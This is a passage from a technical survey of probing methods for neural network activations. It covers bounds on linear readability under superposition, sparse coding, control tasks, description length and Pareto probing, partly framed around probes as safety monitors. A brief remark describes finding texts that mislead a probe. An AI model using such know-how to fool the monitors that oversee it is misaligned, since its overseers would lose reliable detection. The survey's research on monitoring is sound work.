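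A contradiction requires more than one such entry, so Garg and colleagues apply the theorem with δ = ε/k to every group of m/(4k + 1) features. If d is below their bound, each group contains a pair in which one feature's probe responds to the other by more than ε/k. By Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, there are then enough of these pairs that at least one probe responds this strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign. If a text contains k of these same-sign features and no others, the probe's score shifts by more than ε even though the probe's own feature is absent.

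Garg and colleagues prove that the same lower bound holds when features are either on or off and each probe has its own threshold. It also holds when an increasing function, such as the logistic function, is applied to the probe's score.

### A million features, a hundred at a time

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, put numbers into these formulas. With m = 1,000,000 features and k = 100 present at once, k log(m/k) is about 920, while (k²/log k) log(m/k) is about 20,000. They conclude that a typical activation of length 4,096 is long enough for nonlinear decoding but far too short for linear decoding.

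These figures ignore constant factors, and the case also falls outside the theorem's range. The lower bound holds only for an error tolerance ε above √5 k^1.5/√m, which is 2.24 here. A tolerance that large is meaningless, because a probe that always answers 0 is never off by more than 1. The upper bound is also unhelpful, because at ε = 1/2 it gives 2.2 million dimensions, when one million would be enough to give every feature its own dimension.

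A cruder argument does cover the case. Let ε = 1/2, and suppose each row of the table of responses is divided by its diagonal entry, which is more than 1/2. The absolute values of any k off-diagonal entries in a row then add up to less than 1. So the squares of the k largest also add up to less than 1, and each remaining entry is smaller than 1/k in absolute value. The squares of those remaining entries add up to less than m/k², which is 100. Including the diagonal entry, the squares add up to less than 102 in each row and less than 102m in the whole table. For any matrix with rank at most d and m ones on its diagonal, the squares of the entries add up to at least m²/d. So d must be greater than m/102, or about 9,800.

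An activation of length 4,096 is thus too short for linear probes to read all these features in every combination. For nonlinear decoding, the constant seems to be about 2, since recovery began to work at roughly 2k log(m/k) dimensions in simulations where Barin-Pacela and colleagues gave the decoder the true directions. That would be about 1,840 dimensions here.

### One probe on typical texts

The lower bound applies when all the features must be read at once, without failure on any combination of them. A monitor usually needs to read only one feature. If the network reserves a dimension for that feature, a linear probe can read it perfectly, no matter how many features share the other dimensions.

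Even without a free dimension, one probe can do well on typical texts. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw the feature directions at random and assume that each text contains a random set of k features, all with value 1. The positive and negative disturbances then partly cancel, so their total has a standard deviation of about √(k/d) instead of growing in proportion to k.

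For k = 100 and d = 4,096, the standard deviation of the interference is 0.16. A score should be 0 or 1, so with a threshold of 1/2, interference causes an error only when it is at least 3.2 standard deviations from zero. This happens on about 0.07% of texts, so the probe is more than 99.9% accurate. But a million such probes would produce about 690 false positives on every text, alongside the 100 features that are present. A single probe for a feature that occurs in one text in 10,000, the average in this example, produces about seven false positives for every correct detection.

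To read every feature of a typical text correctly, the highest score of an absent feature has to stay below the lowest score of a present one. Among m − k absent features, the highest score is about √(k/d) × √(2 log m). Among the k present ones, the lowest is about 1 − √(k/d) × √(2 log k). A threshold fits between them if

d > k(√(2 log k) + √(2 log m))²,

which is about 6,900 dimensions in the example. If k is very small compared with m, the requirement approaches 2k log m, so on typical inputs the cost is roughly proportional to k even for linear probes. The square returns if an adversary can choose the features after seeing the directions, because he can pick those that all disturb the same probe in the same way.

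### Computing "and" for every pair

Li and colleagues also ask how many dimensions are enough for threshold probes to compute "a and b" for every pair of features (500 billion pairs in the example). The probe for a pair uses the sum of the two features' directions as its weights, so without interference its score is how many of the two features are present (0, 1 or 2).

The number of dimensions needed depends on two choices. The threshold can be 1.5, as in the simple rule for "and", or it can be optimised. And the requirement can be that the expected number of wrong answers approaches zero, or that all answers are right with a probability approaching 1. When log k is negligible beside log m, the dimensions needed are these multiples of k log m:

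| Requirement | Threshold of 1.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors approaches zero | 16 | 4 |
| Probability of no errors approaches 1 | 8 | 2 |

The factor of 16 comes from estimating the expected number of errors. Most errors occur in the roughly km pairs with only one feature present. Their score should be 1, so interference of 1/2 causes an error. A pair's score combines two readings, so the interference has a variance of 2k/d and each of these pairs has an error probability of about e^(−d/(16k)). Multiplying this by km gives the expected number of errors, which becomes small once d is above 16k log(km), or about 16k log m if k is small.

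The pairs share readings, whereas counting treats each pair as a separate chance of an error. The highest score among pairs with one feature present is the highest reading of a present feature plus the highest reading of an absent one. When k is small, the highest present reading exceeds its correct value of 1 by a negligible amount, and the highest absent reading is about √(2k log m/d). Keeping the absent reading below 1/2 requires 8k log m dimensions.

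Raising the threshold from 1.5 to almost 2 divides both numbers by four. The threshold can be this high because only about k²/2 pairs have both features present, so even the lowest of their scores stays close to 2. The higher threshold doubles the interference needed for an error in the far more numerous pairs with one feature present, and the number of dimensions needed is inversely proportional to the square of that interference.

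The expected number of errors can be large even when almost every draw is free of errors. Occasionally a present feature has an unusually high reading, and its pairs with a huge number of absent features all produce errors at once. These rare cases account for most of the average. Li and colleagues simulated an extreme example with k = 1,024 and m = 1,024⁶⁴, using the threshold of 1.5. All 4,096 of their random draws were free of errors, yet the expected number of errors per draw was about 3 × 10¹⁹. The average is the right measure if every false alarm does equal harm, while the probability of no errors is better if a single error spoils the result.

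The four constants are a poor guide at realistic sizes. For a million features with 100 present, log k is a third of log m, and the full formulas behind the table give about 29,500 and 21,500 dimensions in the first row and 27,500 and 20,600 in the second, or 15 to 21 times k log m. The full formulas are also approximations for large k and m. With Li and colleagues' corrections for finite sizes, the 20,600 falls to about 13,800, and the 6,900 for reading single features falls to about 5,000.

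On either calculation, reading single features needs about a third as many dimensions as computing every "and" directly. This is another reason to train a linear probe for each feature first and apply a threshold to each score before combining them. The advantage comes from removing interference before adding the scores, and it disappears as k becomes very small relative to m.

### Combinations that were missing from training

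All of this assumes that the builder has the best weights. In practice she learns them from examples, which may not contain every combination of features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this case with artificial activations generated from up to 10,000 features, with only a few present in each. They labelled an activation positive if the value of feature 1 was above 0.5. Whenever feature 1 was present, the other features present came from the first half of the list in the training data and from the second half in the test data.

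A change in which features appear with feature 1 wouldn't matter if there were no more features than dimensions, because a linear probe could read feature 1 exactly and ignore the others. Under superposition, no linear probe can isolate feature 1 completely, so the features that appeared with it in training become useful evidence. The probe learns weights that suit those features, and interference from a new combination can push its score across the threshold. With up to 500 features, linear probes were about 83% accurate on the new combinations, compared with 50% for guessing.

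The alternative was sparse coding, which works out separately for each activation which features are present. Given a matrix W of feature directions, called the dictionary, it looks for the list of values h that minimises

½‖x − Wh‖² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + …).

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction of the activation, and the second favours lists in which most values are zero. The FISTA algorithm solves this by alternately adjusting the values to improve the reconstruction and shrinking them towards zero. With the true dictionary, a classifier trained on the recovered values was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, even with 10,000 features. The activations therefore contained the information needed for the right answer, but the linear probe could not extract it reliably.

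However, nobody has the true dictionary of a language model. When the algorithm learned the dictionary from data, it reached 92% with up to 500 features but did worse than the linear probe with many more. At 5,000 features, the directions it learned had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones.

### Sparse autoencoders as decoders

Researchers usually learn a dictionary from a language model with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts each activation into a long list of values, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list using its decoder, which serves as the dictionary. The encoder computes all the values in a single pass, typically with one linear layer and a simple nonlinear step. This is much faster than solving a new optimization problem for every activation.

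When an encoder's nonlinear step only sets negative values to zero, each value it produces is the output of a linear probe with a threshold. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues allows for such a step, so its nearly quadratic requirement applies to this kind of encoder too. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the autoencoders' values did no better on new combinations than linear probes on the activations, and more training data did not help.

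The main problem was the autoencoder's dictionary, not its encoder. Many of the learned directions were badly wrong, so replacing the encoder with FISTA while keeping the dictionary brought little improvement.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues found less dramatic results on real language models, using eight text-classification datasets with topics such as professions, product reviews and programming languages. The table gives the mean accuracy of a logistic classifier on the raw activations, on the values from a sparse autoencoder and on those from sparse coding with a learned dictionary.

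| Model | Raw activations | Sparse autoencoder | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.62% | 94.63% | 95.79% |

Sparse coding beat the autoencoder on all eight datasets with Gemma-2-2B and beat the raw activations on six. But its average lead over a plain linear probe was less than 0.2 percentage points on both models, which hardly justifies the extra computation. The training and test texts were also of the same kind. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so no one has tested whether linear probes fail on real models as they did in the simulations.

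There is some evidence that learned dictionaries improve with size. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that if activations are sums of a few features from a large set, and are varied enough, that set is essentially unique. Any smaller dictionary that also describes every activation exactly must use at least twice as many features for some activations. They also show that, under further conditions, a dictionary that is too small should recover the most common features first and add others as it grows.

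They tested this on two large models that turn texts into vectors for search and similar tasks. About 70% of the features in sparse autoencoders of size about 4,000 had a match in every larger one, up to a size of about 131,000. These matches are encouraging, but autoencoders of different sizes could learn the same wrong directions. In the simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues could compare the learned directions with the true ones, which nobody can do for a trained language model.

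### Why linear probes work as often as they do

Linear probes on real activations do much better than the worst case suggests. One explanation is that the transformer itself needs linear access to its features. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) observes that attention copies information between positions through linear maps, and that the model also scores possible next tokens with a linear map. The paper argues that a feature that passes through one of these steps must occupy the same directions in every context, so a linear probe can use those directions too.

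In one experiment, a small transformer was trained to divide numbers modulo 97 with an MLP in place of its usual linear output layer. In some runs, the model was about 95% accurate, while a linear probe on the same activations was only about 20% accurate. In other runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. A network with a nonlinear output can therefore solve a task without making the answer linearly readable.

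The accompanying theorem is weaker than it sounds because, under its definition, the network communicates a feature only if a linear readout can recover it. A builder can't use the theorem to determine whether the property she cares about is such a feature. For example, a user's harmful intent could affect the model's answer only through nonlinear combinations with other features, and then the argument wouldn't guarantee that a linear probe could find it.

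A network also doesn't have to make all its features accessible at once. Garg and colleagues note that a layer with n neurons can apply only n linear probes to the previous layer's activation, so it can't read exponentially many features separately. The network can therefore keep interference low for the features that the next layer uses and have higher interference for the rest.

Shi and colleagues describe studies of small models in which training gave the most important features their own dimensions, made less important ones share dimensions, and dropped the least important. Features that rarely occurred together could share a dimension with little interference by pointing in opposite directions. A probe may therefore face much less interference than random directions would produce if its feature matters to the model's predictions, and more if the feature matters little.

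## Measuring a probe's complexity and checking that it has not learned the rule itself

A probe may have enough weights to learn a rule from the labels even if the property is not easy to read from the network's activations. To rule this out, researchers measure how complex the probe is. They also train the same probe on labels or activations with which it should fail, and compare the scores.

### Weights, rank and neurons

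The crudest measure of a probe's complexity is its number of weights. This roughly indicates how many examples training will need, but it depends more on the network's width than on the rule. A linear probe has the same number of weights whether the feature is easy to read or barely readable. Penalising large weights or training on less data limits what the probe can learn but doesn't change the count.

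Rank is a useful measure of complexity for linear probes with several outputs. A linear probe that assigns one of 45 parts of speech to an activation of length 1,024 is a 45 × 1,024 matrix. Limiting its rank to 10 forces the probe to compress each activation into ten weighted sums before assigning a part of speech. Rank has an advantage over counting nonzero weights because an invertible change of coordinates leaves it unchanged. But a linear probe with a yes-or-no output has a single row of weights, so its rank is always one.

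*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) also uses the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main axes). The nuclear norm is easier to penalise during training than rank. For a single row of weights, it equals the row's Euclidean length, so it can distinguish between yes-or-no probes. However, it depends on the scale of the activations, because if they are ten times as large, weights one tenth the size give the same verdicts.

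Another option is to limit how many neurons the probe uses. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on at most k neurons from a network's MLP layers. The nonlinear step in these layers acts on each neuron separately, which makes a single neuron more likely to represent a meaningful feature. The vector that passes between layers has no preferred coordinates, so there is little reason to expect a sparse probe to work there. Trying every set of k neurons is rarely feasible, so one of their methods trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, and retrains, repeating until k are left.

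In seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, researchers found single neurons that respond almost only to French text or to code in the language Go. Setting one French neuron to zero raised average loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest. Detecting other features took several neurons. Individual neurons that responded to "social security" also responded to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of three of them separated that phrase almost perfectly from everything else.

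A probe that fails with one neuron and succeeds with three may have found superposition, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that the model could instead be representing a feature like "living female soccer player" with three neurons that each have a clear meaning. The sparsest probe may also leave out important neurons that duplicate the ones it uses.

The number of neurons a probe uses doesn't reflect how many its builder searched through. Suppose each of the roughly 12,000 neurons in the smallest model fired at random on half of all texts. With ten labelled texts, about 12 neurons would match every label by chance, but with 30 texts, almost certainly none would. But more data doesn't help if the negative examples are badly chosen. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for titles of scientific papers, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were on section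 headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to lower the score.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

Even a linear probe can be complex enough to fit random labels. Suppose a builder has 2,000 training examples whose activations are linearly independent vectors of length 4,096. She replaces the labels with coin flips, coded as +1 and −1, and looks for weights w that satisfy w·x = y for every example, where x is the activation vector and y is the label. These 2,000 independent equations in 4,096 unknowns always have a solution, whatever the labels are. With those weights, the probe scores 100% on its training data.

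Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many labellings a linear rule can produce when there are more examples. His theorem requires the points to be in general position, which *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) defines as every set of up to n of them being linearly independent, where n is the number of dimensions. For p such points and a plane through the origin, *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives the number of separable labellings as

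C(n, p) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose n−1)].

*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains the proof, which adds one point at a time. A separable labelling of the first p points produces two new labellings if some separating plane passes through the new point, because tilting the plane slightly one way or the other gives that point either label. Otherwise it produces only one. Requiring the plane to pass through the new point removes one dimension, so C(n−1, p) of the old labellings produce two. Hence C(n, p+1) = C(n, p) + C(n−1, p), and the formula follows.

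The formula gives all 2ᵖ possible labellings when p is at most n, and half of them when p is 2n. A probe with a constant term behaves as if it had one more dimension, because the constant is a weight on a coordinate that always equals 1. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that, for such a probe, the formula with n + 1 in place of n gives an upper limit for any set of points. For the four corners of a square, it gives 14 of the 16 labellings, and the missing two are exclusive-or and its opposite.

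When d = 4,096, half of all labellings of 8,194 examples are separable. That share falls sharply around this point, so random labels are almost certain to be separable with 7,500 examples and almost certain not to be with 9,000. The drop approaches a step as the dimension grows, according to *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019). Marks had fewer statements than dimensions in his exclusive-or experiments, so his probes could have fitted any training labels, and only their accuracy on held-out statements counts as evidence.

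Cover's number can overstate what a probe will fit in practice. If the activations lie in a 300-dimensional subspace, 300 replaces n. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that points not in general position always have fewer separable labellings, but that the exact number is harder to find. Real activations may be in general position only because of tiny variations. A probe would need very large weights to exploit those variations, and a penalty on large weights prevents this.

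Pimentel and colleagues measure the capacity directly. They shuffle the labels, train the probe, and record its accuracy on the training data. This works for any kind of probe and takes account of how the builder trains it. In a variant, they also shuffle the words of the texts so that the probe can't use sentence structure to help it memorise the labels. The test needs plenty of data to be informative. With 2,000 examples at d = 4,096, an unpenalised linear probe already fits every shuffled label, so a far larger probe couldn't score higher.

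### Control tasks

A probe that had memorised coin flips would do no better than chance on new items, but a held-out test set can't reveal this if its items also occur in the training set. A probe for parts of speech, for example, could learn that "dog" is a noun and "of" a preposition, and most words in a new sentence will have occurred in training too.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a test for this kind of memorisation. They used ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, and sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically annotated English. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, keeping the tag frequencies of the real data. "Dog", for example, might be tagged as a preposition everywhere it occurs. A probe can tag new sentences correctly only by recognising each word and having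 memorised its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

The table gives their results for ELMo's first recurrent layer. The weight counts are calculated for activations of length 1,024 and leave out constants.

| Probe | Weights | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no rank limit | 46,080 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
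| Linear, rank 10 | 10,690 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 1,069,000 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 10,690 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but they differ widely in how much they can memorise, and even the linear probe memorises a good deal. The rank-10 linear probe and the small MLP have the same number of weights and both compress the activation into ten numbers, but the MLP's nonlinear step raises its accuracy on random tags by 16.6 points. The small MLP also memorises more than the unrestricted linear probe, which has over four times as many weights, a result that could not have been predicted from parameter count or rank.

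Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was the usual way to restrain one, but it did not consistently make the MLPs more selective. Smaller hidden layers and penalties on large weights worked better, though only at some settings. Training on fewer sentences helped with labelling parts of speech, but it considerably reduced accuracy on the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically.

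Selectivity is more difficult to interpret on that harder task. An MLP probe was 92.3% accurate, compared with 89.0% for a bilinear probe, but it scored 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was −0.7. The control task assigned each word one of three fixed behaviours, such as always pointing to the first word of the sentence. These behaviours are probably easier to learn than English syntax. A negative selectivity therefore doesn't show that the MLP found no syntax in the activations, and Hewitt and Liang conclude that the activations contain some syntax that a bilinear probe can't extract.

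Selectivity also depends on the activations. The same kind of linear probe got 71.2% of random tags right on ELMo's first layer but about 65% on its second, evidently because words are harder to recognise there. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a similar criticism. It questions the assumption that random labels keep the representation from helping, because if the probe alone were responsible for the control score, it should do as well on any representation. The paper's own probe, which prompts the language model itself, scored 74.48% on a control task. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite.

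Belinkov observes that control tasks suit properties of single words but that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Barez and colleagues describe a control task simply as assigning random labels to inputs. But if every text got its own random label, any probe would score at chance on new texts, and selectivity would be accuracy minus a constant. The random labels therefore have to depend on something that recurs in the test set and that the probe might use as a shortcut.

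*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method in this way. Its probes predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a successful answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which measures how well the probe can use position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Average AUROC was higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, and all 50 probes at the main layers did better with the real labels.

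*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses a weaker control. It swaps whole label sequences between inputs, using small models trained on artificial tasks such as tracking parity. On parity, the control probes scored 50% and the real ones at least 99.97%, so the real probes are clearly reading something that varies with the input. But beyond what position alone predicts, swapped labels contain no rule that carries over to new sequences, so even a very flexible probe would probably have passed this control.

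### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure accuracy and effort together by counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. If a probe gives the correct label probability p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits for it, which is the logistic loss in bits. A label takes 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.15 bits at p = 0.9.

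The recipient also needs the probe, so the code's length must account for it. The online code does this indirectly. Alice has the activations and the labels, while Bob has only the activations. They agree in advance on the type of probe, the training procedure and the random starting point.

1. Alice sends the first block of labels without any compression.
2. Both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
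3. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block, and Bob uses his copy to decode it.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3, training a new probe each time, until Bob has every label.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, which would cost 1,000 bits uncompressed. The costs might be as follows.

| Labels | Method of encoding | Bits per label | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | No probe | 1.00 | 100 |
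| 101–200 | Probe trained on 100 labels | 0.60 | 60 |
| 201–400 | Probe trained on 200 labels | 0.36 | 72 |
| 401–1,000 | Probe trained on 400 labels | 0.23 | 138 |

The last 900 labels take 0.3 bits each on average, which brings the total to 370 bits. If the probe had learned more slowly, the middle blocks would have taken more bits, even if its final accuracy had been the same. A probe trained on all 1,000 labels might encode them in 150 bits. Voita and Titov treat the difference, here 220 bits, as the number of bits needed to describe the probe itself.

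Their other method, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. It learns a range of values for each weight instead of a single number. Weights that can vary widely without harming the predictions take few bits to send, and training removes hidden units whose weights take more bits than they save by improving the predictions.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's data, using an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives accuracies and online code lengths in thousands of bits.

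| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First recurrent layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second recurrent layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took far more bits because they needed a larger probe. On the first recurrent layer, the variational code cut the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random ones. Code lengths were also more stable than accuracies. The recurrent layer with the higher accuracy changed with the random seed, but the first layer always had the shorter code. Across ten probe sizes, accuracy on the word vectors was higher for random tags at eight sizes, but the code was shorter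 for real tags at all ten.

Description length still depends on the builder's choices. Pimentel and colleagues object that, for codes that encode the probe's weights directly, the result depends on the prior, which sets in advance which weights take fewer bits, and that someone could choose a prior to favour a particular probe. The online code has no explicit prior, but its length depends on the training procedure, the block size and the order of the examples.

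A short code also does not rule out shortcuts. A probe may need only a handful of examples to learn to recognise attacks by their length, which would make the code very short.

### Usable information

Description length combines two things: how well the best probe in a family could predict the labels and how hard that probe is to find. Usable information isolates the first of these. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define it for any family V of predictors. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average loss that a member of V can reach on the label Y without seeing the activation X, and H_V(Y|X) the lowest it can reach with X. The usable information is the difference,

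I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to show why it helps to restrict V. An intercepted message contains full information about the enemy's plans in the ordinary sense, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but it contains almost no usable information for a reader without the key. Decrypting the message increases the usable information, so the data processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information.

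For example, suppose an activation contains only two independent features, each present half the time. Logistic regression can extract no usable information about their exclusive-or, because its best prediction is 50% in every case. A quadratic probe can extract as close to one bit as desired if its weights are large enough. If a later layer writes the exclusive-or along its own direction, a linear probe can also extract nearly one bit.

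*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) also describes a way to measure usable information for a single example, by comparing the probability a predictor assigns to the correct label with and without the input. If the input raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the example has 0.85 bits of usable information. If the input lowers it to 0.1, the value is −2.3 bits, meaning the predictor does better without the input. A builder could use this measure to find texts that mislead a probe.

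Usable information has to be estimated from a finite sample, and Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for N examples, and the other grows with the family's capacity to fit random noise. At d = 4,096 with 2,000 examples, a linear probe with no limit on its weights can perfectly fit labels assigned by coin flips, so the estimate from the training data would be one bit when the true value is zero. A reliable estimate therefore requires held-out data or a limit on the weights.

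### Random vectors and untrained networks

A researcher can replace the activations instead of randomising the labels. The simplest replacement gives each word a fixed random vector. A probe on these vectors can learn only which label goes with which word, so its score shows how well word identity alone predicts the labels. The activations of a network with random weights are a stronger baseline because they also contain information about the surrounding words.

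These baselines do surprisingly well. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors but passed them through an untrained recurrent network. A linear probe on that network's output identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for probes on ELMo's two trained layers. Probes trained to find the word that each word depends on, a task that requires more context, scored 79.9% on the untrained network and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer.

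An untrained network makes many properties of its input linearly readable because it destroys little information. If its word vectors are random and have thousands of dimensions, any two are nearly at right angles, so a linear probe can tell words apart with little interference. Random layers usually preserve most of these differences, so properties that depend mainly on the word, including most parts of speech, are easy to read. Random mixing between positions also adds traces of the neighbouring words. The nonlinear steps compute many arbitrary combinations of the input, and a linear probe can sometimes assemble a nonlinear rule from these. But linear probes could no longer read Marks's exclusive-or once he had shuffled the model's weights.

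Description length separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random matrices. On a part-of-speech dataset, the probe's accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the description length of the labels, measured with an online code, grew from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. With the word vectors alone it was 462,000 bits, so even random mixing of context helped considerably.

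Very simple probes can make a baseline look better than the trained model. Pimentel and colleagues compared the language model BERT with one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the place reserved for the current word and zeros everywhere else. When they considered only the simplest probes, the one-hot vectors appeared to contain more grammar than BERT, because a word's identity is the best single clue to its part of speech and a one-hot vector presents that identity in the most convenient form possible. The researchers call the conclusion nonsensical and take it as a reason to use harder tasks and to consider accuracy together with complexity.

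Methods that learn features without labels need the same check. In a 2026 experiment by Shi and colleagues, sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

### How datasets produce or hide the difference

Even if a probe is clearly more accurate on a trained network than on an untrained one, that doesn't prove that the trained network represents the property. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained probes to pick a word's neighbours from 8,282 candidates, using only that word's activation. On BERT, they named the next word correctly 62.3% of the time at the best layer and the previous word 51.2% of the time, compared with 12% or less on BERT's initial word vectors.

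A probe for grammar could therefore be recovering the neighbouring words and working out the grammar from them. Random labels and random vectors can't rule this out, because they test only for memorisation. An untrained network also mixes in information from neighbouring words, but a trained one may store those words more accurately, and the probe would then do better on the trained network even if neither network represented grammar. Kunz and Kuhlmann doubt that any baseline can show whether the probe is working out the grammar itself while nobody fully understands what the activations contain. Their objection applies to claims about what a network represents, and much less to comparisons of how easy a property is to extract.

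Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, found the opposite problem, in which the dataset hides a real difference. They examined 17 datasets commonly used to probe for grammar and meaning and found many test items that also occurred in the training data. By their count, looking up these items could solve 97% of the Penn Treebank's part-of-speech test but only 3% of a test on relations between nouns.

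They then removed the items that could be looked up from the test sets and tested again, using BERT, a similar model called RoBERTa, and versions of both with random weights. On 11 of the 17 datasets, accuracy fell more for the random networks. On a task that divides sentences into phrases, an MLP probe lost 10% of its accuracy on BERT and 32% on the random version. The random network's earlier score had come largely from memorising repeated items, which made it look closer to BERT than it was. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that an ordinary linear or MLP probe can distinguish trained from random networks if the test set contains no repeated items, and that description length isn't inherently better at this. Removing repeated items takes little effort, so it makes sense to do that before trying more elaborate measures.

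Another way to check whether a probe is computing the answer itself is to train the same kind of predictor on the raw input. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, used linear probes to read a language model's estimates of hidden facts about a game, such as its opponent's strategy. They also trained linear predictors directly on the game information stated in the prompt. These came close to the probes only for the opponent's strategy, which is nearly a count of how often the opponent chose each action. For the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium, which are nonlinear functions of the prompt, the linear predictors stayed near chance while the probes did much better, so a linear probe could not have computed those answers from the raw numbers by itself. Probing an untrained network would still be a useful comparison, because its random nonlinear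 steps might also have given a linear probe some of what it needed.

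## Plotting accuracy against complexity and choosing a probe

A builder who can measure complexity doesn't have to settle on one probe in advance. She can train many and compare them:

1. Choose a measure of complexity, such as rank or the accuracy a probe reaches on shuffled training labels.
2. Train probes across a wide range of complexities, starting with heavily restricted ones.
3. Plot each probe's accuracy on held-out data against its complexity.
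4. Discard every probe that a simpler one equals or beats.
5. Choose among the rest according to what the probe is for.

The probes that remain after step 4 form the Pareto frontier. Hewitt and Liang's four part-of-speech probes are an example, with accuracy on random tags as the measure of complexity. Step 4 removes the small MLP, because the unrestricted linear probe is just as accurate on real tags (97.2%) and less accurate on random ones. The other three remain, but accuracy on real tags rises only from 97.0% for the rank-10 linear probe to 97.3% for the large MLP. Because this gain is so small, the rank-10 probe is the sensible choice for most purposes. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes with the usual default settings have far more capacity than they need.

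The builder should draw the frontier on validation data and keep the test set for evaluating the probe she picks. Barez and colleagues also recommend comparing the probes with ones trained on random representations. If she draws a second frontier for those probes on the same axes, she can see at which complexities the trained network has an advantage.

If accuracy rises sharply once the probes become nonlinear, the only reason may be that the labels were badly chosen, as black and white were for the Othello model.

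### Pareto probing

Pimentel and colleagues proposed plotting accuracy against complexity in *Pareto Probing* because a researcher can easily do well on either measure alone. If only accuracy counts, she can train larger probes until almost any representation looks good, which amounts to ordinary research on part-of-speech tagging. Judging by simplicity alone would rank one-hot vectors above BERT.

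They compare representations by a single number, the Pareto hypervolume, which is an area when there are two axes. Each probe covers a rectangle that extends from its complexity to the right-hand edge of the plot and from zero up to its accuracy. The hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1 and representation A has three probes on its frontier.

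| Complexity | Accuracy | Distance to next probe or edge | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 85% | 0.2 | 0.17 |

The hypervolume of A is 0.59. If representation B has a single probe with complexity 0.1 and accuracy 70%, its hypervolume is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so B ranks above A even though probes on A can be much more accurate.

The ranking also depends on where the complexity axis ends. If it ran to 2 and no larger probe did better, A would have an area of 1.44 and B 1.33. Some complexity measures, including the nuclear norm, have no upper limit, so the researcher must set one. Pimentel and colleagues set it at 400 for two of their tasks and advise publishing the curves along with the area.

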